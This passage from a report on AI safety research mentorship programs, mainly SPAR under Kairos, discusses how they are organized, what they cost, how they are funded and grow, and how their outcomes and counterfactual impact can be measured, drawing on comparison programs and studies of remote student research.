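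The program started late partly because the organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and then found that nobody else on the team could write it. A teammate's custom reviewing software took several days to fix and improve, and working by hand was faster. The guides to each research topic also took far longer to write than expected. A commenter suggested that the organizer should have dropped the feedback and started on time, which seems right. Next time, the organizer plans to prepare for at least three months and promise feedback to only 50 people. SPAR now allows about three months between opening a round to mentors and starting research.

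Berkeley's other problem was that it couldn't immediately repay teams for compute. When mentees have to pay first, those with less money will run smaller experiments or wait. SPAR later let mentors request compute funding in their applications, so the team could know its budget before the first meeting. Organizers should also give teams prepaid accounts where they can, because even if refunds are prompt, someone needs to have the money up front.

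### Making up for the distance

MARS brings its teams together for a week at the start, when people can ask small questions without arranging a call. Fully remote programs need other ways for participants to get to know each other. Future Impact Group runs co-working sessions, which give people with jobs or classes a fixed time to work alongside others. It also holds opening and closing events and short research sprints, invites guest speakers, and helps projects that run into trouble.

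SPAR added most of its social events later. SPAR told mentees in 2025 that it was considering socials and skills training. By the time it advertised the spring 2026 round, it offered virtual coffee chats and in-person meetups. Kairos's contractor was to hold social events online or organize meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Boston or New York. In its research manager posting, Kairos also promised monthly events for mentors and mentees, such as workshops and talks.

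Meetups in those cities are easy to arrange because many people in AI safety already live there. For the same reason, they are least helpful to mentees who have nobody nearby to talk to. A coffee chat is more useful to those mentees, especially with a mentee from another team. The two can compare how often their mentors meet them and find out whether two weeks of failed experiments is unusual. Organizers could also use the chats to introduce mentees in the same time zone, who could then work together without staying up late.

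### Warning signs

Mentors and organizers can catch many problems early if they agree beforehand on what should prompt a call. The table lists some reasonable triggers, which organizers can adjust to the size of their program.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The task list hasn't changed for two weeks | The tasks are too large, or nobody has time | Choose one task that takes two or three hours and give it to a named person |
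| One mentee speaks for the team at every meeting | The others are stuck or have stopped working | The mentor meets each of them alone that week |
| A mentee stops answering messages | Exams, illness or lost interest | Ask privately whether they want fewer hours, and move any urgent task to someone else |
| The mentor cancels two meetings in a row | A new job or a deadline | The organizer calls the mentor and looks for a co-mentor if the problem will last |
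| The midterm report has plans and reading but no result | The question is too big | Cut the project to one experiment or one case |
| An experiment is waiting for money | Nobody has approved or paid for compute | The organizer provides credit, or the team runs a smaller test meanwhile |

A mentor shouldn't assume that a quiet mentee is lazy. Someone who planned to work ten hours a week and now has four can still do useful work if the team knows about the change.

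### Demo Day

SPAR ends its rounds with an online event in Gather Town, a website where visitors move an avatar around a map and video chat with whoever is nearby. In spring 2024, SPAR tentatively planned a poster session for the day after final reports were due. The 2025 event fell on May 11, six days before the round ended. An earlier date gives teams a reason to have something presentable before the last week and time to fix mistakes that visitors point out.

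SPAR (2025) announced more than 45 projects from over 160 researchers, but the event's website listed 43. The poster session lasted one hour, so a visitor who wanted to see all 43 would have had less than a minute and a half for each. An hour of short talks and a 90-minute career fair followed. The best poster and the best talk won $2,000 each. The second- and third-place posters and the runner-up talk won $1,000 each, bringing the total to the $7,000 that SPAR later advertised.

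Eight organizations were due at the career fair: METR, MATS, Goodfire, Gray Swan AI (which tests the security of AI models), Constellation (a research center in Berkeley), Safe AI Forum, Arcadia Impact and Catalyze. Some of these run training programs, so a mentee could ask about further study as well as jobs.

The next event, on December 13, 2025, was about twice as large. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects. Kairos counted 80 for the round, perhaps because some teams divided their work into several presentations. SPAR lengthened the poster session to 90 minutes, which still left only about a minute per project for anyone who tried to see them all. Teams at an event this size should put their main result in the poster's title, because most visitors will read nothing else.

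The career fair now included Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. SPAR reserved the first half hour for participants, then opened the fair to the public for an hour. This was a good change, since mentees had worked for three months and would otherwise have competed with the public for a few minutes with an employer.

Demo Day is also useful to researchers, who can hear about results that may not appear in a paper for months and meet people they might hire. Prospective applicants can see what a three-month project usually produces and ask mentees what their mentors were like. The December event suited them well because applications for the next round opened four days later. One reader of the May announcement was grateful that people far from the main AI safety centers could take part without paying to travel.

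Both poster sessions began at hours that were difficult for some people in Asia, 10:30 p.m. in Delhi and 2 a.m. in Tokyo. SPAR could ask each team for a two-minute recording and leave the posters online for a week, with a way for viewers to send questions. That would also help visitors who missed most of the posters.

As of early October, SPAR does not appear to have announced a date for its autumn 2026 Demo Day. This isn't surprising, since the forum notice for the December 2025 event went up only three days beforehand. With more than 500 mentees expected, the autumn event could have well over 100 posters, and SPAR may need to split them into sessions by topic.

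### Continuing after the round

SPAR reports that many teams continue working together after the round, and that this has led to publications and jobs. A mentor's offer to continue is good evidence of what the mentor thinks of a mentee, because continuing takes more of the mentor's time. A mentee's refusal is harder to interpret, since the mentee may just have a summer job.

A team that continues after the program also loses most of its structure, because it no longer has a final report or Demo Day ahead of it. People who agreed to three months may feel awkward about leaving, so the mentor should ask each mentee privately whether they want to stay. The mentor should then set a new end date, ideally within two months. The team also needs to agree on who will finish the paper, who will be an author and who will pay for compute.

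A team that loses people may have to wait for replacements. In January 2026, Kairos said there would probably be no other SPAR round until autumn, so a project that lost two of its three mentees when the spring round ended in May would have had to recruit elsewhere or pause for several months. Before anyone leaves, they should put their code and notes where the others can find them and spend half an hour explaining what still doesn't work.

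## Paying for a program and making it larger

SPAR had 38 mentees in its first round, in spring 2023, and expected well over 500 in its eighth, in autumn 2026. It has run two rounds every year, so all of its growth has come from larger rounds.

| Round | Projects | Mentees | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | About 12 | 38 | Count |
| Autumn 2023 | 18 in the first of two waves | Unknown | Partial count |
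| Spring 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Summer 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | More than 160 | Count |
| Autumn 2025 | 80–90 | 309 | Count |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | Probably more than 400 | Count of projects, estimate of mentees |
| Autumn 2026 | Unknown | Well over 500 | Kairos's expectation |

The figure of 309 mentees for autumn 2025 is Kairos's count, which replaces the more than 200 that SPAR had expected earlier. The table gives a range for the number of projects in that round because Kairos counted 80, while SPAR's later growth figures imply about 90. The mentee estimate for spring 2026 comes from a Kairos job advertisement that gave the size of a typical round without specifying which round.

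Kairos says SPAR has grown fivefold since it took over the program. The first round under Kairos had 160 mentees, and five times that is 800, so Kairos is presumably either counting from a smaller, earlier round or expecting far more than 500 mentees.

### Why one more mentee costs little

Kairos chose to build programs in which each extra participant adds little cost. In spring 2025, SPAR described itself as a virtual, part-time, volunteer program, and all three features save money. SPAR needs no housing or offices, and mentees receive no stipend. Mentors read the applications, interview applicants and supervise the projects, so each new project comes with most of the labor it needs.

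Full-time programs cost far more. In autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for compute, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel. At that price, 500 SPAR mentees would cost $15 million a round. A SPAR mentee on ten hours a week works only 130 hours, compared with at least 400 for a MATS fellow, but even at the same cost per hour, the round would cost nearly $5 million.

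SPAR is cheap to run partly because it relies on unpaid time from mentors and mentees. If each of the 137 projects in spring 2026 had one mentor who gave the minimum two hours a week, the mentors gave about 3,560 hours in total, worth roughly $214,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Mentees give far more hours than mentors do, and someone who needs a paid evening job may not be able to take part.

SPAR still has to pay for staff, compute and events. Kairos advertises base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for junior staff and $140,000 to $195,000 for senior staff, with higher pay in expensive cities. If SPAR admitted 1,000 mentees a year, one more research manager at $125,000 would add $125 per mentee. Staff costs rise in steps, because the same team can handle a few more projects at no extra cost until it runs out of time and Kairos has to hire someone.

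Compute costs rise more directly with the number of projects. If every project in a round of 137 received SPAR's maximum grant of $30,000, the total would be $4.1 million. Actual spending is presumably far lower, since many policy projects need very little computing. Demo Day costs much less because it is held online. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* mentions $7,000 in prizes, which would come to $14 per mentee in a round of 500.

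A program could also charge its mentees, as some commercial online research programs do. A $500 fee from 1,000 mentees a year would raise $500,000, enough for about four junior salaries at Kairos. But it would deter some of the people a remote program is best placed to reach, such as students in poorer countries. Mentors who volunteer their evenings might also object to the program charging for their help. SPAR would do better to look for donors first.

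### From an unfunded pilot to $50 million

The Berkeley organizers ran the 2023 pilot without a grant, according to their SPAR report. SPAR later received support from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, but the amount is unclear. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $189,350 to SPAR, while Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists one of $13,300. Both use the same words to describe the purpose, which was to match aspiring researchers with mentors, and neither gives a date or explains the difference. These may be two grants, or one whose size changed, so adding the figures could overstate the total.

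The amount matters a good deal for judging what SPAR could do at the time. At Kairos's current rates, $189,350 would pay one junior employee for about 18 months, while the smaller sum would cover less than half of one maximum compute grant.

Kairos's new funding is much larger. Coefficient Giving has given it $50 million for two years, which Kairos calls one of the funder's largest commitments to bringing people into AI safety. The money covers all of Kairos's programs, and Kairos hasn't published SPAR's share. Kairos seems to have plenty of money for staff. If the 18 people it hopes to employ by the end of 2026 earned an average of $175,000, their salaries would total about $3.2 million a year, roughly an eighth of the annual budget.

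Relying on one large funder is also risky. Kairos says that Coefficient Giving substantially shaped the strategy behind its new plans, so if the funder changed its mind, SPAR could lose money and direction. A two-year grant covers only about four rounds. An organizer with a grant like this should decide early which parts of the program to keep if the next grant is much smaller. For SPAR, those would probably be matching mentors with mentees, some compute and Demo Day.

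### What growth strains

More funding can't quickly increase the number of experienced mentors. If teams keep an average of three or four mentees, growing from 500 mentees to 1,000 would require roughly 125 to 170 more projects. MATS graduates can mentor for SPAR, but MATS also competes with SPAR for mentors. It needed 100 for summer 2026 and now runs three fellowships a year.

The work of screening applicants can grow faster than the program, as it did when applications rose to 6,000 for autumn 2026. Individual support also suffers as a program grows. In January 2026, when SPAR was preparing for its 137-project round, Kairos had three staff for all its programs. Even if all three had worked only on SPAR, each would have had to support about 46 projects. They were also running Pathfinder, Kairos's program for organizers of university AI safety groups, which Kairos said had 65 fellows at 51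 universities the previous autumn.

An organizer who wants to expand a program can recruit more mentors or try to support more participants with the same amount of mentor time. A group of computer science academics took the second approach close to its limit.

### Crowd Research

*Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes three projects that let anyone with an internet connection do research under an academic. Four academics from Stanford, UC Santa Cruz and Cornell Tech led the projects over two years. They accepted everyone who signed up, 1,697 people from 62 countries, so they had no applications to screen. About 74 percent of participants came from institutions outside the world's top 500 for research.

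Each week, the academic set a task that would take five to ten hours, such as reading papers, proposing an experiment or writing code. Participants worked alone or in teams for about six days, posted their results, and spent a day commenting on each other's work and voting for the best. The academic and two part-time assistants could concentrate on the submissions with the most votes. They discussed those in an hour-long video broadcast, invited some of the participants who had submitted them to speak, and set the next task.

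The academics generally spent about two hours a week on this, more near deadlines. SPAR sets the same minimum for a mentor, who might have three or four mentees. The participants did the rest of the supervision by judging each other's work and, in some cases, leading it. When a task needed close coordination, such as building a feature or writing part of a paper, the academic put one participant in charge of it for the week. Some of these leaders volunteered, and the academics nominated others whose submissions had consistently earned high ratings.

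Vaish and colleagues had to change the design several times. They made reviewers' names public because anonymous reviews were needlessly negative. They also began setting several tasks at once, because with one task a week some people waited weeks until the project needed their skills. In the computer vision project, teams developed competing proposals until the academic picked one for everybody. Many people whose proposals lost became discouraged, and some teams did far less afterwards. The other two projects developed their ideas collectively to avoid this.

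With so many people on a project, no academic could know who had done what. Participants therefore decided the order of authors themselves. Each had 100 points to divide privately among the others. A version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, then turned the points into scores:

*sᵢ* = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σⱼ(*sⱼ* × *cⱼᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is person *i*'s score, *N* is the number of people, and *cⱼᵢ* is the share of person *j*'s points that went to *i*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Points from people with high scores count for more, which makes it harder for a small group to push its friends up the list.

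Suppose 20 people working on a paper each have 100 points to give, and four of them give all their points to their team leader. Nobody outside the team gives points to anyone in it. A simple count gives the leader 400 of the 2,000 points, or 20 percent. If the leader gives points only to outsiders, the formula cuts the leader's score to 3.3 percent, below the average of 5 percent. But if the leader divides all 100 points among the four supporters, the score is 11.9 percent, because credit keeps circulating within the team. Vaish and colleagues dealt with groups that trade credit this way by adjusting *d* and limiting how much of a score one person could pass to another.

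One team that rarely worked with anyone else gave nearly all its points to its leader, who would have been second author on a simple count but came fifth under the formula. The formula also gave more weight than a simple count to leading tasks and contributing code, and less to sending chat messages. The academic and the leading participants then chose a minimum score for authorship. On one paper, 36 people became authors and 41 appeared in the acknowledgments.

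Participants mostly thought the results were fair but still argued about them. People complained about their position no matter how high it was, and in rare cases accused each other in public. Some were annoyed that others could turn up two days before a deadline, talk a lot in the chat and become authors.

All three projects produced posters. One project, on a fairer online marketplace for small paid tasks, also produced two full papers at leading conferences, with 37 and 28 authors. Reviewers had rejected an earlier paper that tried to cover the whole project. The computer vision project stopped when one of its academics went on sabbatical, and the third project's main paper was still unfinished in 2017.

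Two full papers is a modest result for almost 1,700 sign-ups, but the academics cared more about giving people access to research. Of the 33 survey respondents who had received a recommendation letter, 21 had an offer from a university or company. These were among the most committed participants, and nobody knows how many would have received offers anyway. For many of them, though, the academic was the only person at a well-known university who could recommend them.

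Only 15 percent of those who signed up for the marketplace project were still active after ten weeks. The most common reason people gave for leaving was that they couldn't catch up after exams, which 53 percent mentioned.

SPAR shouldn't replace its small teams with this model, because a mentee in a team of three gets personal advice and doesn't need an algorithm to work out authorship. But a SPAR mentor with 20 or more mentees could borrow the weekly tasks and peer review. SPAR could also try one open project for applicants it turns away. If 1,000 joined and 15 percent stayed for ten weeks, 150 people would get some research experience, and the organizers might find a few they should have admitted.

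### Kairos's plan to spend more

Kairos is now moving toward more staff time for each participant. Its earlier profile described its lean team as "a feature, not a bug", because a small team could decide quickly and try new things. Kairos changed course in February 2026, citing more funding, more confidence that it could run ambitious projects, and a new view of which people the field lacked. It had grown from three staff to 12 by the time it announced the $50 million.

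Kairos wants SPAR to keep growing, hire more staff and offer better support. It still wants to use staff time efficiently but no longer plans to keep variable costs, such as compute, as low as possible. This seems right, because if a team waits two weeks when nobody will approve $300 for an experiment, the program saves very little and wastes a good part of a three-month project.

However, only one of the ten openings Kairos listed was specifically for SPAR. Kairos had also just hired a new head for the program. The other openings were for university groups, workshops, a residency, a talent database, an incubator for new organizations and a team for short projects.

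A commenter on the announcement warned Kairos not to scale too quickly and to be ready to fire people afterwards, or it would be stuck with an organization it didn't know how to manage. Another worry was that Kairos was trying to do too many things at once and overestimating how clearly it could define success in each new area. The commenter admitted to not knowing much about how Kairos was organized, but the concern is reasonable. By the end of the year, most of the staff will have been there for less than 12 months. SPAR needs people who remember what went wrong in the last round, which its new head can't yet do.

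Another reader asked whether training more safety researchers might let AI companies move faster. Suppose companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make AI more capable. If high salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities work, a shortage of safety researchers may be what holds a company back, and a program that trains more of them removes that limit. Someone who runs a university AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about good outcomes and also supports policy work. The reader wasn't satisfied and wanted a serious effort to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse. The reader's argument assumes that companies slow down when they lack safety staff, which nobody in the exchange tried to show. It also applies less to SPAR's policy projects than to its technical ones. But doubling the program's size would double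 any such harm, so SPAR should discuss the question with mentees before they apply for jobs.

### When researchers aren't the scarcest people

In April 2026, Kairos argued that AI safety now had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. Generalists are people who can start and run projects, manage staff, organize events or handle operations. Kairos thought the field had become much better at training researchers but still had too few people who could turn large amounts of money into working projects. MATS seems to agree, since it added a track for founders and people who build the field.

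Kairos hires generalists, so it has seen the shortage firsthand, but its own hiring difficulties may make the shortage look more widespread than it is. Either way, the shortage affects SPAR directly, because the staff who would support more mentees are generalists. Even with money for five research managers, Kairos could struggle to find them.

If Kairos is right, an extra SPAR place is worth less than it used to be, at least when it only produces another junior researcher. It may still be worth filling because it costs so little. Kairos also believes that a small share of participants account for most of the benefit, and it pays particular attention to roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants, which is about 50 people in a round of 500. Doubling the round would add another 50 like them only if the new mentees and mentors were as good as the current ones.

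SPAR can train some generalists without changing its basic design. Mentors already practice managing people. On larger teams, one mentee could run the meetings, manage the budget and keep track of who is waiting for what, as the team coordinators did at AI Safety Camp. A mentee who does this well and finds the experiments dull would be a good candidate for Kairos's residency for generalists, or for a job running the next round of SPAR.

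## Judging whether a program works

A program can do well on one result and badly on another, so organizers should decide which results they care about before they collect any figures. For example, a mentee who learns in three months that they dislike research may avoid five years on the wrong PhD, but they add nothing to the program's list of papers or its count of people in AI safety jobs.

### Four results to measure

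| Result | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful research | Other researchers or officials use the work, or someone repeats the experiment and gets the same answer | The team posted a paper |
| Skills | Mentees do better on a research task after the round than on a similar one before it, and the person marking doesn't know which came first | Mentees feel they learned a lot |
| Information about who is suited to research | A year later, mentees still think they were right to continue or stop, and mentors' ratings match how people did in later jobs | Mentees enjoyed the project |
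| People moving into AI safety jobs | More accepted applicants than similar rejected ones have these jobs a year or two later | Some former mentees have these jobs |

Improving one of these can make another worse. A mentor who hands over a nearly finished experiment will probably get a paper, but the mentees won't learn much about choosing a question. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* raises a similar problem with closer supervision, which might improve the research but would make a good project weaker evidence of the participants' own ability.

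The same essay counts it as a success when someone attends the camp and decides that alignment research isn't for them. To count these cases, organizers will have to ask former participants, because a search for alumni in AI safety jobs will miss them.

### Papers and conference acceptances

SPAR claims on its website that most projects lead to papers co-authored by mentees, either published or posted online as preprints without waiting for peer review. It gives no number and doesn't say which rounds it means. Of the 46 projects in spring 2025, "most" could mean anywhere from 24 to 45.

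The claim is plausible, since every team has to write a final report anyway, and turning a decent report into a preprint may take only a few more weeks. But although a preprint shows that the team finished something, the work may still be poor. Judging programs by their preprints also undervalues policy projects, because it leaves out results such as a private memo that changes an official's mind.

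SPAR also advertises that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted some of its research. That could mean as few as one paper at each, and SPAR doesn't say whether the papers were in the main program or in workshops, which are usually easier to get into.

The dates are a little puzzling too. On its page for the May 11, 2025 Demo Day, SPAR claims that both conferences had already accepted projects from that spring's round. NeurIPS normally announces decisions in September, so perhaps SPAR updated the page later, or a project had started before the round.

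SPAR could resolve these questions by publishing a list of every project in a round, including those that produced nothing, with links to any output. It should wait until a year after the round ends, since papers often appear months later. At ten minutes per project, listing the 137 projects from spring 2026 would take about 23 hours. To judge quality, SPAR could then ask two outside researchers to read 20 randomly chosen papers and mark the ones they would use in their own work.

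### The 80 people in full-time jobs

When Kairos announced its new funding, it reported that around 80 people had gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. An AI agent used all of Kairos's past program data to search for people who now worked full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand, confirming the job and deciding whether the employer met Kairos's fairly high bar for a mission-aligned organization in AI safety or policy.

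Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and it may well be too low. The manual checks could only remove people the search wrongly included, not add people it missed. An automated search could easily miss someone with no public profile or a confidential government job. If the search found four out of five of the people who qualify, the real number would be 100. The count also leaves out people who do safety work for employers that don't meet Kairos's bar, and many recent participants haven't had time to find a job.

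The 80 people come from all of Kairos's programs, not just SPAR. The others include support for university group organizers, a residency for generalists and a series of in-person workshops. Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety into full-time work. If it is right, the workshops may account for a disproportionate share of the 80.

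A percentage would be more useful than a count. Kairos (2026) says in a job advertisement that it has trained more than 1,200 people through its flagship programs, and 80 is 6.7 percent of 1,200. Perhaps 400 of the 1,200 were in SPAR's spring 2026 round, which ended only in May. If those 400 are excluded, and few of them were among the 80, the share is about 10 percent. Both percentages are rough because the 80 and the 1,200 may not cover exactly the same programs.

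The nearest comparison is AI Safety Camp. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used surveys and tracked former participants, and estimated that 5 to 10 percent plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, which Holton and Yagudin wrote. They disclosed that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The directors and organizers could comment before publication, but Holton investigated independently.

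The similar percentages suggest that expecting a third of mentees to have AI safety jobs within a year or two is too hopeful. They don't show that SPAR and the camp work equally well, because Kairos counted any full-time role that met its bar, including policy jobs, while Arb counted researchers.

### Impact within five to nine months

When Kairos started, it estimated that the most talented people it supported would take one to three years to have an impact. It now thinks the most promising people in its programs take about five to nine months. The faster pace matters because a student who needs three years to become useful may be too late if powerful AI systems arrive within a few years. The new estimate affects how Kairos spends money, and Kairos cites it as a reason to support more people early in their careers.

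The estimate covers roughly the top tenth of SPAR mentees and perhaps the top 30 percent of university group organizers, not the typical mentee, though Kairos finds it hard to define the group precisely. If Kairos picks these people partly because they moved quickly, that selection partly explains the short time.

It's also unclear when the measured time starts and what ends it. Kairos's explanation is mostly about people making faster and riskier career changes, which it attributes to a stronger sense of urgency. Some have dropped out of university to work on AI safety, and others have left well-paid jobs to study intensively. Someone who has quit a job to study hasn't had an impact yet. Those who don't find work afterwards may have given up a lot, so a program that celebrates fast moves should find out what happened to the people who made them.

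Recent data can make people seem to find jobs faster than they do. Suppose Kairos checked in September 2026 on people who had joined SPAR in February. Anyone who had already found a job would have taken about seven months or less, even if most people needed two years, because the slower ones wouldn't have jobs yet. Kairos can avoid this problem by counting everyone who started in a round and reporting the share with jobs after 6, 12 and 18 months. If the 12-month share rose from one round to the next, that would be good evidence that people were finding jobs faster.

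### What would have happened anyway

A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. In their report on the SPAR pilot, the Berkeley founders called producing "counterfactual alignment researchers" a primary goal of university groups.

A program's effect is hard to measure because programs pick people who are already heading into the field. The pilot's successful applicants generally had good research experience in machine learning. Somebody with that background who spends their evenings on AI safety might well have found a job in it without SPAR. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* describes the same problem. Participants came away more convinced that they could contribute, but the camp had selected people whose involvement was already increasing.

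When a program becomes more selective, it gets harder to tell how much it helps its mentees. SPAR accepted a much smaller share of applicants for autumn 2026, so its new mentees will probably do better in the job market than earlier ones, even if the program teaches them no more.

Kairos believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of the 80 people. It points out that it works with people early on, that many of the 80 had attended no other AI safety programs, and that it surveys participants before and after its own programs. This evidence makes some effect likely. But someone who attended only Kairos's programs may also have been influenced by a friend at an AI safety organization or a professor, and a list of programs wouldn't show that.

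A former participant's specific account of their own path is more useful than general praise. In the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, someone at Apollo Research said that the camp's sixth edition had brought him into the field. He thought its counterfactual effect on him was probably high, because he knew of no other formal program that could have replaced it. He may be right, but people who left the field after the camp are less likely to join a discussion about funding it.

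Surveys have the same weakness. MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these came mostly from engaged and successful people, and that their views on what MATS did for them are subjective.

This uncertainty also affects cost estimates. In an appeal for funding, AI Safety Camp cited a preliminary result from Arb that the camp created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. If half of those researchers would have entered the field anyway, each additional one would cost $24,000 to $60,000. That could still be a good use of money, but donors comparing programs need to know which of the two costs they are looking at.

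### A test that SPAR could run

The best available comparison is between applicants who got a place on a project and applicants who nearly did. Both groups applied for the same work in the same month, and the same mentor thought well of them. But mentors presumably take the people they like best, so the accepted group would still be somewhat stronger, and the comparison would make SPAR look more effective than it is.

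A small lottery would fix that. After mentors have chosen the rest of their team, SPAR could ask each willing mentor to name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for the final spot, neither of whom has an offer from another SPAR project. SPAR would pick one at random and follow both for 18 months. The mentor would still choose everyone on the team, and the applicant who missed out would have had a fair chance.

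With applicants' permission, Kairos could use the automated search that found the 80 people to look up both accepted and rejected applicants. SPAR then wouldn't need everyone to answer a survey, which rejected applicants have little reason to do. Whoever checks the search results by hand shouldn't know which applicants got a place.

The number of people needed depends mostly on how big the effect is. Suppose a share *p*₁ of the near-misses and a share *p*₂ of the accepted applicants end up in AI safety jobs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about this many people:

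*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Near-misses with jobs | Accepted applicants with jobs | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |

If each of 137 projects supplied one pair, SPAR could detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent after two rounds. A rise from 5 to 10 percent may be more realistic, given the figures from Kairos and Arb, and detecting it would take four rounds, or two years of admissions plus the wait for results. The test would probably take longer, because some mentors will refuse and some projects will have no near-miss.

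SPAR could get an answer sooner by counting people who enter a full-time program such as MATS as well as those who find jobs. If that raised the two groups' shares to 20 and 35 percent, 136 people in each would be enough, which is about one round.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a program runs this lottery over several rounds, until 200 people have places and 200 have narrowly missed out. Eighteen months later, 40 of the accepted people and 24 of the others have full-time AI safety jobs.

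A program that followed only its own participants would report 40 people in jobs. But 12 percent of the near-misses found jobs without the program, so about 24 of the accepted people probably would have too. The program's effect is the other 16 jobs, or 8 percentage points.

Even the estimate of 16 extra people is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points, so the program might have helped as few as two people or as many as 30. If it spent $1,500 on each accepted person, the total was $300,000. That is $7,500 for each of the 40 people but $18,750 for each of the extra 16, rising to $150,000 for each extra person if there were only two.

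Without the lottery, the program might have compared the people its mentors chose with the ones they turned down. If the mentors' good judgement explained three points of the eight-point difference, the program would deserve credit for 10 people instead of 16.

The lottery can't show whether the field gained 16 workers. Some of those people may have taken jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled. Organizers can get a rough idea by asking a few employers how their second choice compared with the person they hired.

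### What studies of remote student research found

Organizers can measure participants' skills much sooner than they can track their later jobs. SPAR hasn't published any skill measurements, but American universities learned something about remote research in 2020, when the pandemic forced undergraduate summer programs online.

Erickson, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Do This at a Distance?!*, studied 275 students in 23 life science programs. They held focus groups in the middle and at the end of the summer, and surveyed students about their mentors. Students in 15 programs praised the mentoring, and students in 15 programs emphasized how much they had learned, often about coding. Students rated their relationship with their mentor 5.31 out of 6 on average.

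They were less happy with how little contact they had with other students. In 12 programs, students missed getting to know one another. Some enjoyed online game nights, but others had already spent all day on Zoom and didn't want more of it. Several groups suggested working on a shared call, where they could ask quick questions as they would in a lab. Students also struggled with how little structure remote research gave their days.

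A few students had real trouble with their mentors. One could contact their mentor only at a set weekly meeting, except in an emergency, and was often stuck until the next meeting. Erickson and colleagues recommend that programs set clear expectations about how often mentors communicate and ask students about their mentors halfway through the program.

Hess, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Virtually the Same?*, surveyed students before and after programs that averaged about nine weeks to see whether the students had changed. In all, 227 students in 22 programs answered both times. The study covers largely the same programs as the other paper, so the two aren't independent evidence.

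| Measure | Scale | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in research skills | 1–6 | 3.65 | 4.27 |
| Seeing oneself as a scientist | 1–6 | 4.64 | 4.92 |
| Sharing scientists' values | 1–6 | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Intention to attend graduate school | 1–5 | 4.36 | 4.38 |
| Intention to have a research career | 1–5 | 4.21 | 4.31 |
| Feeling that research demands sacrifices | 1–6 | 3.47 | 3.44 |

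Only confidence rose clearly for the group as a whole. The averages differ by 0.62 points, and the estimated growth is 0.87 in a statistical model that adjusts for students' programs and earlier research experience. On the other measures in the table, students who started low tended to rise more than those who started high. This pattern can appear by chance, because people with unusually low scores often score closer to average the next time, but Hess and colleagues tested for this and ruled it out.

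The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that remote research caused the gain or that it works as well as meeting in person. Hess and colleagues recommend randomly assigning students who are willing to do either format. The students may also have been grateful to have anything to do that summer, and a student can become more confident without getting better at designing experiments.

Some programs could compare formats directly. *Comparing undergraduate research experiences before, during, and after the COVID-19 quarantine* followed a four-week program that was in person in 2019, remote in 2020 and a mixture in 2021. It found that scores rose during the program on every measure, including confidence in research and sense of belonging, despite the changes of format. But the groups had only 26, 33 and 34 students. A comparison of the first two would often miss any difference smaller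 than about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and most changes in teaching have smaller effects than that.

*Reimagining a summer research program during COVID* (Eakin, Ianni and colleagues, 2022) could compare two remote groups with three earlier in-person ones because the program it describes had collected data on students' learning since it began. SPAR should likewise ask mentees the same questions every round, so that it can check, for example, whether their answers improve after it hires research managers.

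SPAR differs from these programs in ways that could help or hurt it. The students in Hess's study worked about 35 to 40 hours a week, roughly 315 to 360 hours in total, which is more than even the busiest SPAR mentee works. Most SPAR projects need only a computer, while much of biology needs a laboratory. *Engaging Undergraduate Students in Online Data Science Research* (Lessard, Boukari and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that placed 65 students with 49 mentors in 2020, and finds that data science was especially practical to do online.

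SPAR's mentees also choose a remote program, while most of the students in 2020 had expected to meet in person. *Effectiveness of online social science undergraduate research experiences* suggests that this matters, because students who had switched from in-person study felt they had lost a community, while those who already studied online valued the new connection. SPAR mentees with nobody nearby who works on AI safety are probably more like the second group.

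The finding about students who started low is a problem for a selective program, because mentees who already intend to work in AI safety have little room to become more committed, though they can still learn. If SPAR wants to change people's plans, it should save some places for capable applicants who aren't yet sure about the field.

### Does a bad project mean a bad researcher?

The commenter who called project results noisy was most worried about bad results. A project can fail because the mentor disappeared, the question was too big or a teammate quit. Hess and colleagues similarly warn that, in student research generally, two students who spent the same number of terms in a lab may have had very different experiences.

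One bad result should change an organizer's mind about a mentee only a little. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that 30 percent of mentees would make strong researchers. Their projects go well 60 percent of the time, and everyone else's go well 35 percent of the time. One bad project then lowers the chance that a mentee is in the strong group from 30 to 21 percent, while one good project raises it to 42 percent. Two bad projects, with different mentors and teams, would lower it to 14 percent.

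Mentors and mentees learn more from a project than its result. After three months, a mentor has seen whether a mentee notices mistakes and asks sensible questions, even if the experiment never worked. The mentee has learned what an ordinary week of research feels like. A mentee who was bored every week has learned something useful if they can tell whether research itself or just that topic bored them.

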